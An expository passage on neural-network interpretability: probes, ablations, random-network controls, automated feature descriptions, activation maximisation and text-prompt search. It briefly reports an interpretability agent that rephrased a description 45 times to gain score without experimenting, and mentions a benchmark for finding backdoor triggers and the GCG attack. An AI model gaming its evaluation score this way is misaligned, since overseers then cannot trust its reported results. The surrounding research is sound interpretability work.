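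### Information the model does not use

If a probe predicts a property accurately, the activations contain enough information to work out that property. The model itself may never do so, as with $h_2$ in the door-sensor network.

The same is likely in large networks, because a layer that preserves most of the input also preserves most of what anyone could infer from it, whether or not the model needs that information. If a language model's task is to count the words in a restaurant review, a probe may still be able to tell from its activations whether the reviewer liked the food. Training the probe on more reviews would make it more accurate, but wouldn't show that the model uses this information. An analyst can test whether the model uses it by removing or changing the information and checking whether the output changes.

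*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* applies this test to latent reasoning models. Most language models that reason step by step write the steps as text, but a latent reasoning model feeds its final activations back in as the next input for a few rounds before it writes an answer. People can't read these "latent thoughts" directly, so researchers have looked for patterns in them.

One such model, Coconut, learned to find paths through a graph of connected facts. Its successive thoughts seemed to represent several paths at first and then only those that led to the target, much as a search algorithm narrows its options. The thoughts of another model, CODI, seemed to contain the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

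The 2026 study found both patterns again, but also found them in models without the supposed mechanism. A "pause" model went through the same training stages as Coconut, but it used learned filler tokens in place of thoughts and had no feedback. It showed the same search-like pattern. In arithmetic, its filler positions matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did.

The researchers then removed the thoughts, or the filler tokens, and measured accuracy again:

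| Model | Graph task, intact | Graph task, removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, altered training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The search-like pattern appeared on the graph task, where Coconut did just as well without its thoughts. On arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without them. In the last row, removing the thoughts raised arithmetic accuracy, so those thoughts affected the answers, often for the worse.

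Unchanged accuracy shows that the thoughts were unnecessary, but they may still have had an effect while they were present. A network can have a second route to the same answer that takes over when the first is gone. The study therefore added a test based on activation patching, in which the researchers pasted activations from a first run into a second run on a prompt with a different answer. They scored the result as

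$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}},$$

where $D$ measures how far the second run's output probabilities are from those of the first. A score of 1 means that the pasted activations fully restored the first answer, and 0 means they did nothing. On the graph task, pasting in the thoughts restored nothing in any of the models. On arithmetic, pasting in all the thoughts together gave the strongest recovery for Coconut and CODI.

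Even on the graph task, the thoughts had some effect. The researchers found the directions within each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive, and amplified them. In Coconut and the pause model, strong amplification of these directions changed the answer more often than equally strong amplification of random ones. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree. The result is hard to interpret because the amplification went up to a hundredfold, and a thought scaled that far may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. The researchers acknowledge that interventions can push a model into unfamiliar states, and that different mechanisms can fit the same result. Their main experiments also used small models based on GPT-2.

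### Structure in networks that learned nothing

The pause model was a control for one mechanism. A more drastic control is to replace a network's weights with random numbers, so that nothing it learned remains. If a method is supposed to reveal what a network learned in training, its results should be much worse on the randomized network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then sampled 100 features from each, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

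Another control helps explain why. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to nearly chance. A network with random weights still starts from the same vector each time the word "bank" appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and the description "the word bank" will predict the feature's activations well. Fuzzing measures how well a description predicts activations, so the high score is correct, but it isn't evidence that the feature came from training.

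The trained and random networks did differ in how many words a typical feature responded to. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 if the feature responds to a single token, and 3 if it responds equally to eight. In trained networks, the average entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks it stayed low. Autoencoders can therefore find something in trained networks that random ones lack, but the usual scores don't measure it. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with random networks.

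The problem also occurs outside autoencoders. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests of noise produce about fifty false positives.

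*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a BERT with random weights. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, summarised each layer's activations by their main directions of variation, and tested whether each direction correlated with the review being positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment to some extent.

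These two results need different corrections. The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with a thousand tests a result must reach 0.005% instead of 5%. The researchers don't expect their weak correlations to meet this stricter threshold. The probe's success could be real, so such a correction may not remove it. Words like "awful" presumably leave a consistent trace in random activations too, and a probe can learn to recognise it.

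A probe should be compared with a null model, such as the same network with random weights, analysed in the same way. Suppose a probe gets 85% right on the trained network and 70% on the random one. At most, the 15-point difference is evidence of something learned. The dead-salmon paper applied a formal version of this test to probing, and some discoveries disappeared while many of the remaining effects became much smaller. Other null models are useful for narrower questions. Randomising one block of layers shows what that block contributes, and a partly trained copy can show when a pattern emerged.

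John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. The analyst leaves the network unchanged, assigns an arbitrary label to each word, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If the probe succeeds, it must have memorised each word's label, so it could have done the same with the real labels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar, because an explanation can pass it even when other, incompatible explanations fit equally well. The comparison can show that a network learned something, but it can't distinguish between the sets of weights that all fit the door-sensor data.

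Autoencoders make the problem of multiple tests worse because they supply tens of thousands of features. An analyst who looks for features that correlate with sentiment will find some by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with a statistical method called knockoffs. For each feature, the method generates a fake partner that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the labels. A classifier then trains on the real and fake features together. If its weights for feature $j$ and the fake partner are $\beta_j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$, the feature's score is

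$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|.$$

A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to luck. The method picks the lowest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q,$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries the analyst is willing to accept.

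Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features from one layer of the smallest Pythia model, with film-review sentiment as the label and $q$ at 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because 11 would give 12/129, about 9.3%, and 12 would give 13/129, just over 10%.

Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A feature can miss the threshold because its signal is weak or because other features carry the same information. The guarantee also depends on how realistic the fake features are, and these came from a Gaussian approximation that may fit sparse features poorly. Passing the threshold shows only that a feature is associated with the labels. The random BERT suggests that such an association can exist without any training or any use of the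 feature by the model.

Another way to judge a method is to compare it with a simpler one. If autoencoder features correspond to the concepts a model uses, probes should be easier to train on them than on raw activations, at least when examples are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence implied another. The study compared probes on up to 128 autoencoder features with five ordinary kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations, mostly using the language model Gemma 2 9B.

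In a large set of probes, a few will do well on the test data by luck. To avoid selecting for that luck, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. An autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered average test performance. The probes also gave no average benefit when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were incorrect. On eight tasks whose test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language, ordinary logistic regression usually did better than the autoencoder probes.

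This result removes one of the more convincing ways to show that autoencoder features are the model's own concepts, but it doesn't prove that the features are meaningless. A dictionary might contain many of the right concepts and still lose information that a probe needs, and Kantamneni and colleagues leave open whether autoencoders help with other tasks.

### Descriptions of the input text

The activations a verbaliser receives contain much of the model's input, so a description that reads like an account of the model's internal state may partly restate that input. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the descriptions contain anything that a reader of the input couldn't have worked out. It tests Patchscopes, which inserts one activation vector into a language model without special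 training, and LIT, which trains the verbaliser to answer questions about all the activations from a layer.

The first tests came from earlier work on verbalisers and covered facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues added a comparison in which they gave the verbaliser's underlying model the original text but no activations.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
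|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of access to a model's internal state. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. With a whole layer's activations, this worked about as well as LIT on most tasks. The result shows that LIT could work this way, though it might not.

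For a stricter test, they trained the target model on facts about invented people that the verbaliser had never seen. In one version, each person's attributes matched what the name would suggest. LIT then named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the model that only had the text. This looks like a success, but a name can give away a country. (The text-only model also tended to write longer answers, and the answer had to appear within 20 tokens.)

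When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes so that they no longer matched the names, accuracy fell sharply on most questions. The target model had learned the shuffled attributes, but the verbaliser's answers fitted the original ones better, so they were apparently guesses based on the names. With made-up names and attributes, both methods scored 0% on all six kinds of question.

To test whether the verbalisers had failed because they lacked the vocabulary for these invented attributes, Li and colleagues also trained LIT's verbaliser on the made-up facts. It still scored 0%. A linear probe on the same activations averaged 25%, with chance at 10%, so the activations did contain some of the information. The probe had the easier task, because it chose from at most ten labels while the verbaliser had to write out the right one, but this difference does not easily explain a score of zero.

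Later verbalisers, the Activation Oracles described earlier, recovered some facts of this kind, so the failure is not inherent to the approach. But the test still requires facts stored only in the target model. On an ordinary benchmark, an analyst can credit the verbaliser only with its improvement over a model given the same text.

### Proposing a description, then testing it

Each of these checks can expose a false description, but only the interventions on latent thoughts show what a unit does. A more general approach is to propose a description from recordings and then test it by manipulating the model.

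Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature by both what activates it and what it does to the output. The two can be quite different. The blog version, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives the example of a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". An analyst who saw only these words would say that the feature represents events, but in the output it promotes "week", "day", "month" and "year". It seems to help the model continue "election" with "year".

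The input test is an active method, although its inputs look ordinary. A language model reads a feature's description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five.

For the output test, the researchers force the feature to an unusually high or low value while the model continues openings such as "I think that". They do the same with two other random features. A second language model then picks which of the three sets of continuations matches the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

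Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three sources of descriptions. One was top-activating examples. Another, vocabulary projection, requires no input at all. It takes the feature's direction $v$ and computes

$$w = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses in its last step to turn activations into a score for every token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that comes just before it. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores in $w$ are those that the feature should promote or suppress most. The last source was an internal intervention: the researchers amplified the feature on 32 short random passages and listed the tokens whose scores changed most. In all three cases, a language model turned the evidence into a description.

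The table gives the share of descriptions that passed each test, for autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Source of the description | Gemma features, input test | Gemma features, output test | Llama neurons, input test | Llama neurons, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.6% | 49.2% | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
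| Effects of amplification | 44.7% | 54.9% | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three, evidence combined | 66.6% | 64.9% | 86.2% | 41.8% |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7% | 66.9% | 84.9% | 44.6% |

(The Gemma features come from the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer.)

Top-activating examples were the best single source for predicting what activates a unit, but the worst for predicting what the unit does. For the Llama neurons, they did barely better than guessing on the output test. Combining the sources usually works best, but not for every kind of unit. For the Gemma features, it beat the best single source by 10 points on the input test and by about 8 on the output test. This advantage nearly disappeared for the Llama neurons, where vocabulary projection alone did slightly better on the output test than any combination of all three.

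The researchers also compared by hand the descriptions from examples and from vocabulary projection for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output description was broader or added something that the examples had not shown. Prompts based on output descriptions also activated 62% of a sample of features from the main stream that had seemed permanently inactive.

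The procedure in this work is fixed in advance, but some systems let a language model plan the experiments. MAIA, which MIT researchers presented in 2024, does this for image models. It generates or edits pictures to test a guess about what a unit responds to, measures the unit's response and revises the guess.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent for language models in *Automating interpretability with agents*. They started with Delphi, a software library that writes descriptions from recorded examples in one step. When they checked its descriptions of 50 autoencoder features by hand, 19 were inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was about the output, two were wrong, and three were hard to understand. One of the two wrong descriptions was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

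The agent can write sentences that should activate a feature, sentences that should not, and pairs of sentences that differ in one way. It can also write sentences meant to disprove its current guess, and amplify the feature while the model generates text. For one feature that seemed to respond to the word "video", the agent tried sentences about music videos. These didn't activate the feature, and the agent concluded that it was about recorded evidence.

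On 27 features, the agent's descriptions nevertheless scored 81.6% on average, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. Human experts who could also test prompts and amplify features scored 67.6%. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times as much as Paulo and colleagues' one-step descriptions.

Two of the three scores in this average, detection and fuzzing, only measure how well a language model can predict recorded activations from a description, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that experiments are a waste of money. For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% for detection. The expert's description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' descriptions were more accurate, but that the extra conditions made them harder for the scoring model to apply. This is plausible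 but not certain, because there were only 27 features and the experts were judging by Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria.

The scores also affected the agent's behavior. It once rephrased a description 45 times to gain 2%, without running more experiments. It rarely amplified features, because what it learned from this didn't improve its scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their effect on the output, and say that every automated method got these wrong. The expert described one of these features as anticipating a next word related to applications, and this description scored 55% for detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. The output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues might well have ranked the expert's description higher.

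## How does activation maximisation find inputs that excite a unit?

Activation maximisation uses optimisation to search all possible inputs for the one that gives a unit the highest activation. It computes this input from the network itself, without a description of the unit or a dataset, whereas an agent that tests a description has to think of the test inputs.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) because they saw two difficulties with using the dataset examples that most strongly activate a unit. They had no good rule for how many examples to keep, and it was hard to tell what the examples had in common. But the input did not have to come from a dataset.

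In its usual modern form, the problem is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\right],$$

where $x^*$ is the input that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. The unit's activation on input $x$ is $a(x)$. The regulariser $R(x)$ is a number that is higher for inputs the analyst considers unrealistic, such as a picture full of static, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

### Climbing the gradient

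Nobody can try every possible picture, so the search starts from one input, often random noise, and improves it in small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left[a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\right].$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is the step size. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

In the door-sensor network, the unit $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$ is inactive on all the natural data. Suppose we search for its preferred input from (0.9, 0.1), with a step size of 0.05 and no regulariser. The sum inside the ReLU is 0.3, so the unit is active, and its gradient is (1, −1). The first step leads to (0.95, 0.05), where $h_3$ is 0.4. The second leads to (1, 0), the input the analyst invented earlier, where $h_3$ is 0.5. The search stops there because sensor values can't go below 0 or above 1.

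The same search never moves from (0.5, 0.5), because the sum inside the ReLU is negative there and the gradient is zero. It doesn't move from either natural input either. It can only start where $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by more than a half. That region covers one eighth of the square of possible inputs, so seven out of eight random starts would fail.

The remedy is to maximise the value before the ReLU, $x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$. Its gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, and ten steps lead from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). Erhan and colleagues did this from the beginning, since by "activation" they meant the unit's summed input before the nonlinearity. A tutorial for Lucid, a widely used library for the method, also maximises values before the ReLU. Another library, visual, reimplements another of Lucid's solutions. For the first 16 steps, it passes a substitute gradient through the ReLUs wherever they would block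 the whole gradient.

ReLUs elsewhere in the network can still prevent gradient ascent from finding the best input. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, constructed simple functions for which the best input is an all-white picture, and showed that gradient ascent doesn't find it. Some pixels have no gradient, and others get stuck at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the function's output although a much better value exists further away.

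Linse and colleagues therefore compute the activation with the original network, but give each ReLU a small positive slope below zero when they compute the gradient. On the image classifier ResNet18, this raised the average activation after 500 steps from about 300 to 330 without regularisation, and from about 100 to 130 with it. The ordinary search evidently missed stronger inputs, so the input it finds is not necessarily the one that excites the unit most.

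### Why unconstrained images look like noise

When $\lambda$ is zero, the search usually produces a picture that people can't recognise. Nguyen and colleagues show an example for the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier. The network classifies the picture as a bell pepper, but it looks like fine-grained noise.

Gradient ascent can raise a unit's activation substantially through tiny changes to a picture because the picture has so many pixels. For small changes, the change in activation is the sum of each pixel value's gradient times its change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that each has a gradient of either 0.001 or −0.001, with no pattern to the signs. Brightening the whole picture by 0.01 would typically change the activation by only about 0.004, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Raising the values with positive gradients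 by 0.01 and lowering the rest by 0.01 would increase it by 1.5. Gradient ascent moves every value in the direction that increases the activation, so the picture takes on the pattern of the signs, and there is no reason for this pattern to resemble a recognisable object such as a pepper.

The design of image networks makes the noise worse. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point to the steps that shrink a picture inside the network by skipping or merging positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They say nobody fully understands why the noise forms. In their experience, a long search tends to bring out some of what the unit really detects, but the noise dominates.

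A search that starts from a photograph can end at an adversarial example, a picture that looks almost unchanged to a person but that the network labels entirely differently. Nguyen and colleagues mention a picture of a school bus whose label changed to "ostrich".

### Constraints on images, from 2009 to now

Erhan and colleagues got clear pictures while constraining only the input's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared values). After each step, they rescaled the input to the average size in the dataset. Otherwise, the activation of a unit that adds up its inputs could increase indefinitely as the input grew.

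Their networks had three hidden layers and were trained on either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural images of 12 by 12. The search ran from nine random starts per unit, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units trained on digits responded most strongly to shapes that looked like parts of digits or "pseudo-digits", while units trained on natural images responded most strongly to gratings and corners. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, different starts led to different patterns.

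Fixing the input's size doesn't keep individual values realistic. If the door sensors' readings only had to satisfy $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, the best input for $h_3$ would be about (0.71, −0.71), but sensor readings are never negative. Erhan and colleagues also let pixels leave their normal range, because restricting them gave worse results.

As networks grew larger, researchers began to penalise the noise directly. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced a penalty on total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the picture slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress sharp edges, which many units detect.

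The same thing can happen to $h_3$. If the two sensors were neighbouring pixels, a smoothness penalty could be $R(x) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$. Writing $d$ for $x_1 - x_2$, the search would maximise

$$d - 0.5 - \lambda d^2,$$

which peaks at $d = 1/(2\lambda)$, or at the largest possible difference, 1, if the formula gives more than that. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the search still reaches (1, 0). With $\lambda = 0.6$, it stops at a difference of 0.83, where $h_3$ is 0.33. With $\lambda = 1$, it stops at 0.5, where $h_3$ is zero. The penalty favours inputs on which the sensors agree, but this unit responds only when they disagree, so an analyst who chose $\lambda = 1$ could conclude that nothing activates it.

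In 2015, Mordvintsev and co-workers at Google introduced **jitter**, which shifts the picture randomly by a few pixels before each step. Noise that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels loses its effect after a shift, but an object such as a pepper remains recognisable. For most of the pictures in their 2017 article, Olah and colleagues combined shifts of up to 16 pixels with rotations of up to 5 degrees and small changes of scale, over 2,560 steps.

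Olah and colleagues also changed the coordinates of the search. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine stripes. They adjusted these waves instead of individual pixels, and scaled the waves so that the fine stripes no longer dominated. This doesn't exclude any picture, but it can change which local maximum the search reaches.

One search normally produces one picture, even if the unit responds to several kinds of input. Olah and colleagues therefore ran several searches together and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between the pictures. For one unit, a single search had produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly responds to fur texture. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a texture and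 colour similar to dog fur.

The results also depend on which number the search maximises. A classifier computes a raw score for every label and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The easiest way to raise a label's probability is often to lower the scores of other labels, and Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising raw scores. Nguyen and colleagues prefer probabilities when the aim is to show what is distinctive about a unit. A picture that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" will probably also score highly for "impala", because the two antelopes look alike.

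**Generator networks.** A second network that has learned to draw realistic pictures is a much stronger constraint. In a method from 2016 that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a generator $G$ turns a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The search adjusts the code rather than the pixels:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \left[a(G(h)) - \lambda R(h)\right].$$

Each step now changes the whole picture in a coordinated way, and the result is always an image that $G$ can produce. The pictures look far more natural, but as Olah and colleagues note, it may be unclear what came from the unit and what from the generator.

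With a generator, the search can also work without gradients. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, describe a method for living brains, where nobody can compute a gradient because the connections are unknown. It starts with 20 random codes and measures the response to the picture generated from each. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, then produces 20 new codes from the codes that drew the strongest responses.

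The method was tested extensively on artificial networks. After 500 rounds, or 10,000 pictures, one output unit had reached an activation of 72.42. The highest activation from any of the 1,431,167 photographs in the ImageNet dataset was 40.55. In earlier work, the method had also found strong stimuli for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) fixed the frequency spectrum of the pictures to make them realistic without a generator's influence. The 2017 method failed on newer architectures such as vision transformers, however many random transformations they added. Its pictures contained far more fine detail than photographs do.

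Their method is called MACO. Each wave in a Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs, and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[a\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathcal{F}(x)\right|.$$

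Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into a picture. The list $r$ holds the average magnitudes, and $\varphi$ the phases. The search averages the activation over random changes $\tau$, which crop the picture and add noise. The method has no $\lambda$ to choose. Fel and colleagues justify it with evidence that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

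One test of MACO used pictures made for 500 of the labels of FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and gave them to other classifiers. One of these, ConvNeXt, assigned the intended label to 96% of the MACO pictures and 52% of those from the 2017 recipe. In a second test, 174 people guessed which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a unit more. People who had first seen MACO pictures made for the unit guessed better than those who had seen pictures from the 2017 recipe. The results for the 2017 recipe did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no pictures.

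Making the images more realistic lowers the activation, though. On FlexiViT, the average score for the target label was 5.1 with the full method and 11.7 without the random crops and noise, but the pictures made without them looked less like photographs.

The right magnitudes don't guarantee a natural picture, since the same waves with random phases look like clouds. For some units, fixing the magnitudes also rules out every input that excites the unit. The spectrum of the two door sensors consists of their sum and difference. In the natural data, the difference is always 0 and the sum averages 1. The only possible pair of readings with this spectrum is (0.5, 0.5), where $h_3$ is inactive. Fel and colleagues accept that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a network has learned, including spurious features.

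Researchers still use most of these constraints. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise the neurons behind a prediction. *SALVE* (2025) applies a smoothness penalty and random transformations to sparse autoencoder features in a vision model. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the method to features inside a diffusion model, which generates images.

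Some newer methods search for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate an image the unit responds to. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that these methods lose information between the prompt and the image, and that hand-designed regularisers can introduce bias. It proposes a method called EnergyDPS to avoid both problems.

### Searching over text

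Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text because it changes the input in small steps, and a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Some early attempts adjusted the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model, and then replaced each one with the nearest real token. The resulting text could excite the unit much less than the adjusted embeddings did.

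Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, search over real tokens instead. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), tries to maximise

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \lambda\, C(t), \qquad C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. $C$ is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. Ordinary passages of 12 tokens average 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues regard anything below 6 as within the normal range.

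The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the unit. For one neuron, the researchers found a fairly readable prompt with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, and a much less readable one with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The less readable prompt scores higher at $\lambda = 0.1$ (9.34 against 6.99), but the readable one scores higher at $\lambda = 1$ (3.86 against 2.00). EPO therefore uses eight values of $\lambda$ at once, spread between 0.1 and 10, and keeps a population of eight prompts.

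To choose which tokens to change, EPO uses a token gradient. Each token in the prompt corresponds to a list as long as the model's vocabulary, with a 1 in the place of that token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient with respect to this list contains a number for every token in the vocabulary, and this number estimates how much the objective would gain if that token were in this position. The estimate is rough because a swap is not a tiny change, so EPO tests candidates by running the model on them. Each round works like this:

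1. For each of the eight prompts, compute the token gradients and keep the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
2. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy swap one randomly chosen token for one of these candidates.
3. Run the model on all 256 copies.
4. For each of the eight values of $\lambda$, keep the copy with the highest objective.

The search starts from random tokens and runs for 300 rounds. It often gets stuck because improving a prompt may require changing two tokens together when changing either one alone makes the prompt worse. To get unstuck, EPO picks a penalty strength at random every 30 rounds, keeps only the best prompt at that strength, and continues from there. At the end, the analyst can choose from a range of prompts, from readable to strongly activating.

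### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of the language model Pythia-12B. They ran EPO on it 60 times, starting from different random prompts. The highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation varied from 0 to 8.6. A single run might therefore have found a prompt with only about a quarter of the highest activation found across all 60.

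Nearly all the prompts with activations above 5 contained a phrase that introduces an example, such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg" or the Spanish "ejemplo". The neuron also responded to misspellings, including "exmaple", and to "example" with a line break in the middle. Combinations such as "ie example, if" also activated it strongly, which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. A dataset search would probably find "exmaple" only if the dataset were very large, and might never find some of the combinations.

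The researchers compared these prompts with the 64 top-activating examples from 500 million tokens of Pythia's training data. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is normal for real text, EPO's activations were higher by 1 to 1.5. At higher cross-entropies, EPO's activations were far higher than those of any example in the data. Many unrelated prompts produced activations below 5, so the label "example neuron" describes only the neuron's strongest responses.

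Inputs that strongly excite a unit don't always show what it does. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO found prompts that produced a higher activation than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6. But the prompts included words for components, numbered lists and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues couldn't say what the neuron does. Such inputs also may not explain the model's ordinary behaviour.

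EPO's advantage also depends on how unnatural the text is allowed to be. In another test, the researchers picked 50 random directions at each of seven layers and looked for prompts that produced activations along them. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO beat a search through 100 million tokens of text. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the dataset search did slightly better.

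### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Results for a few neurons can't show how well a search method works in general. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) provides 715 tasks for comparing methods. In 205 tasks, the aim is to activate a given sparse autoencoder feature. In another 500, the aim is to produce a sentence that changes how a story continues, and in the last 10, it is to find the hidden trigger of a specially trained model.

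Each method is scored on effect and fluency. For features, the effect is the highest activation the method achieves divided by the highest known activation on training text, so a score above 1 means the method found text that activates the feature more strongly than any known training example. Graham and colleagues measure fluency by cross-entropy and only accept text between 3 and 9, a range based on human writing. Very low values are often a sign of repetition. To check this measure, they asked five people to rate 80 texts, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy.

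The benchmark includes two variants of EPO that can change several tokens together. EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts every 50 rounds and asks for more natural versions. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the others, and a gap-filling language model rewrites the rest. The benchmark also includes Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack method from which EPO was developed, which has no fluency penalty. Finally, it tests GPT-4o without any search. GPT-4o is given a description of each feature and its top-activating examples, and writes new text from these.

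The table shows the results for 102 features in Gemma 2 2B, counting only text in the accepted range:

| Method | Features with acceptable text | Average score | Beats training examples | Beats plain EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 101 | 3.11 | 95.9% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 3.56 | 94.9% | 57.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 3.79 | 96.9% | 60.0% |
| GCG | 80 | 2.11 | 68.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 0.45 | 17.3% | 2.7% |
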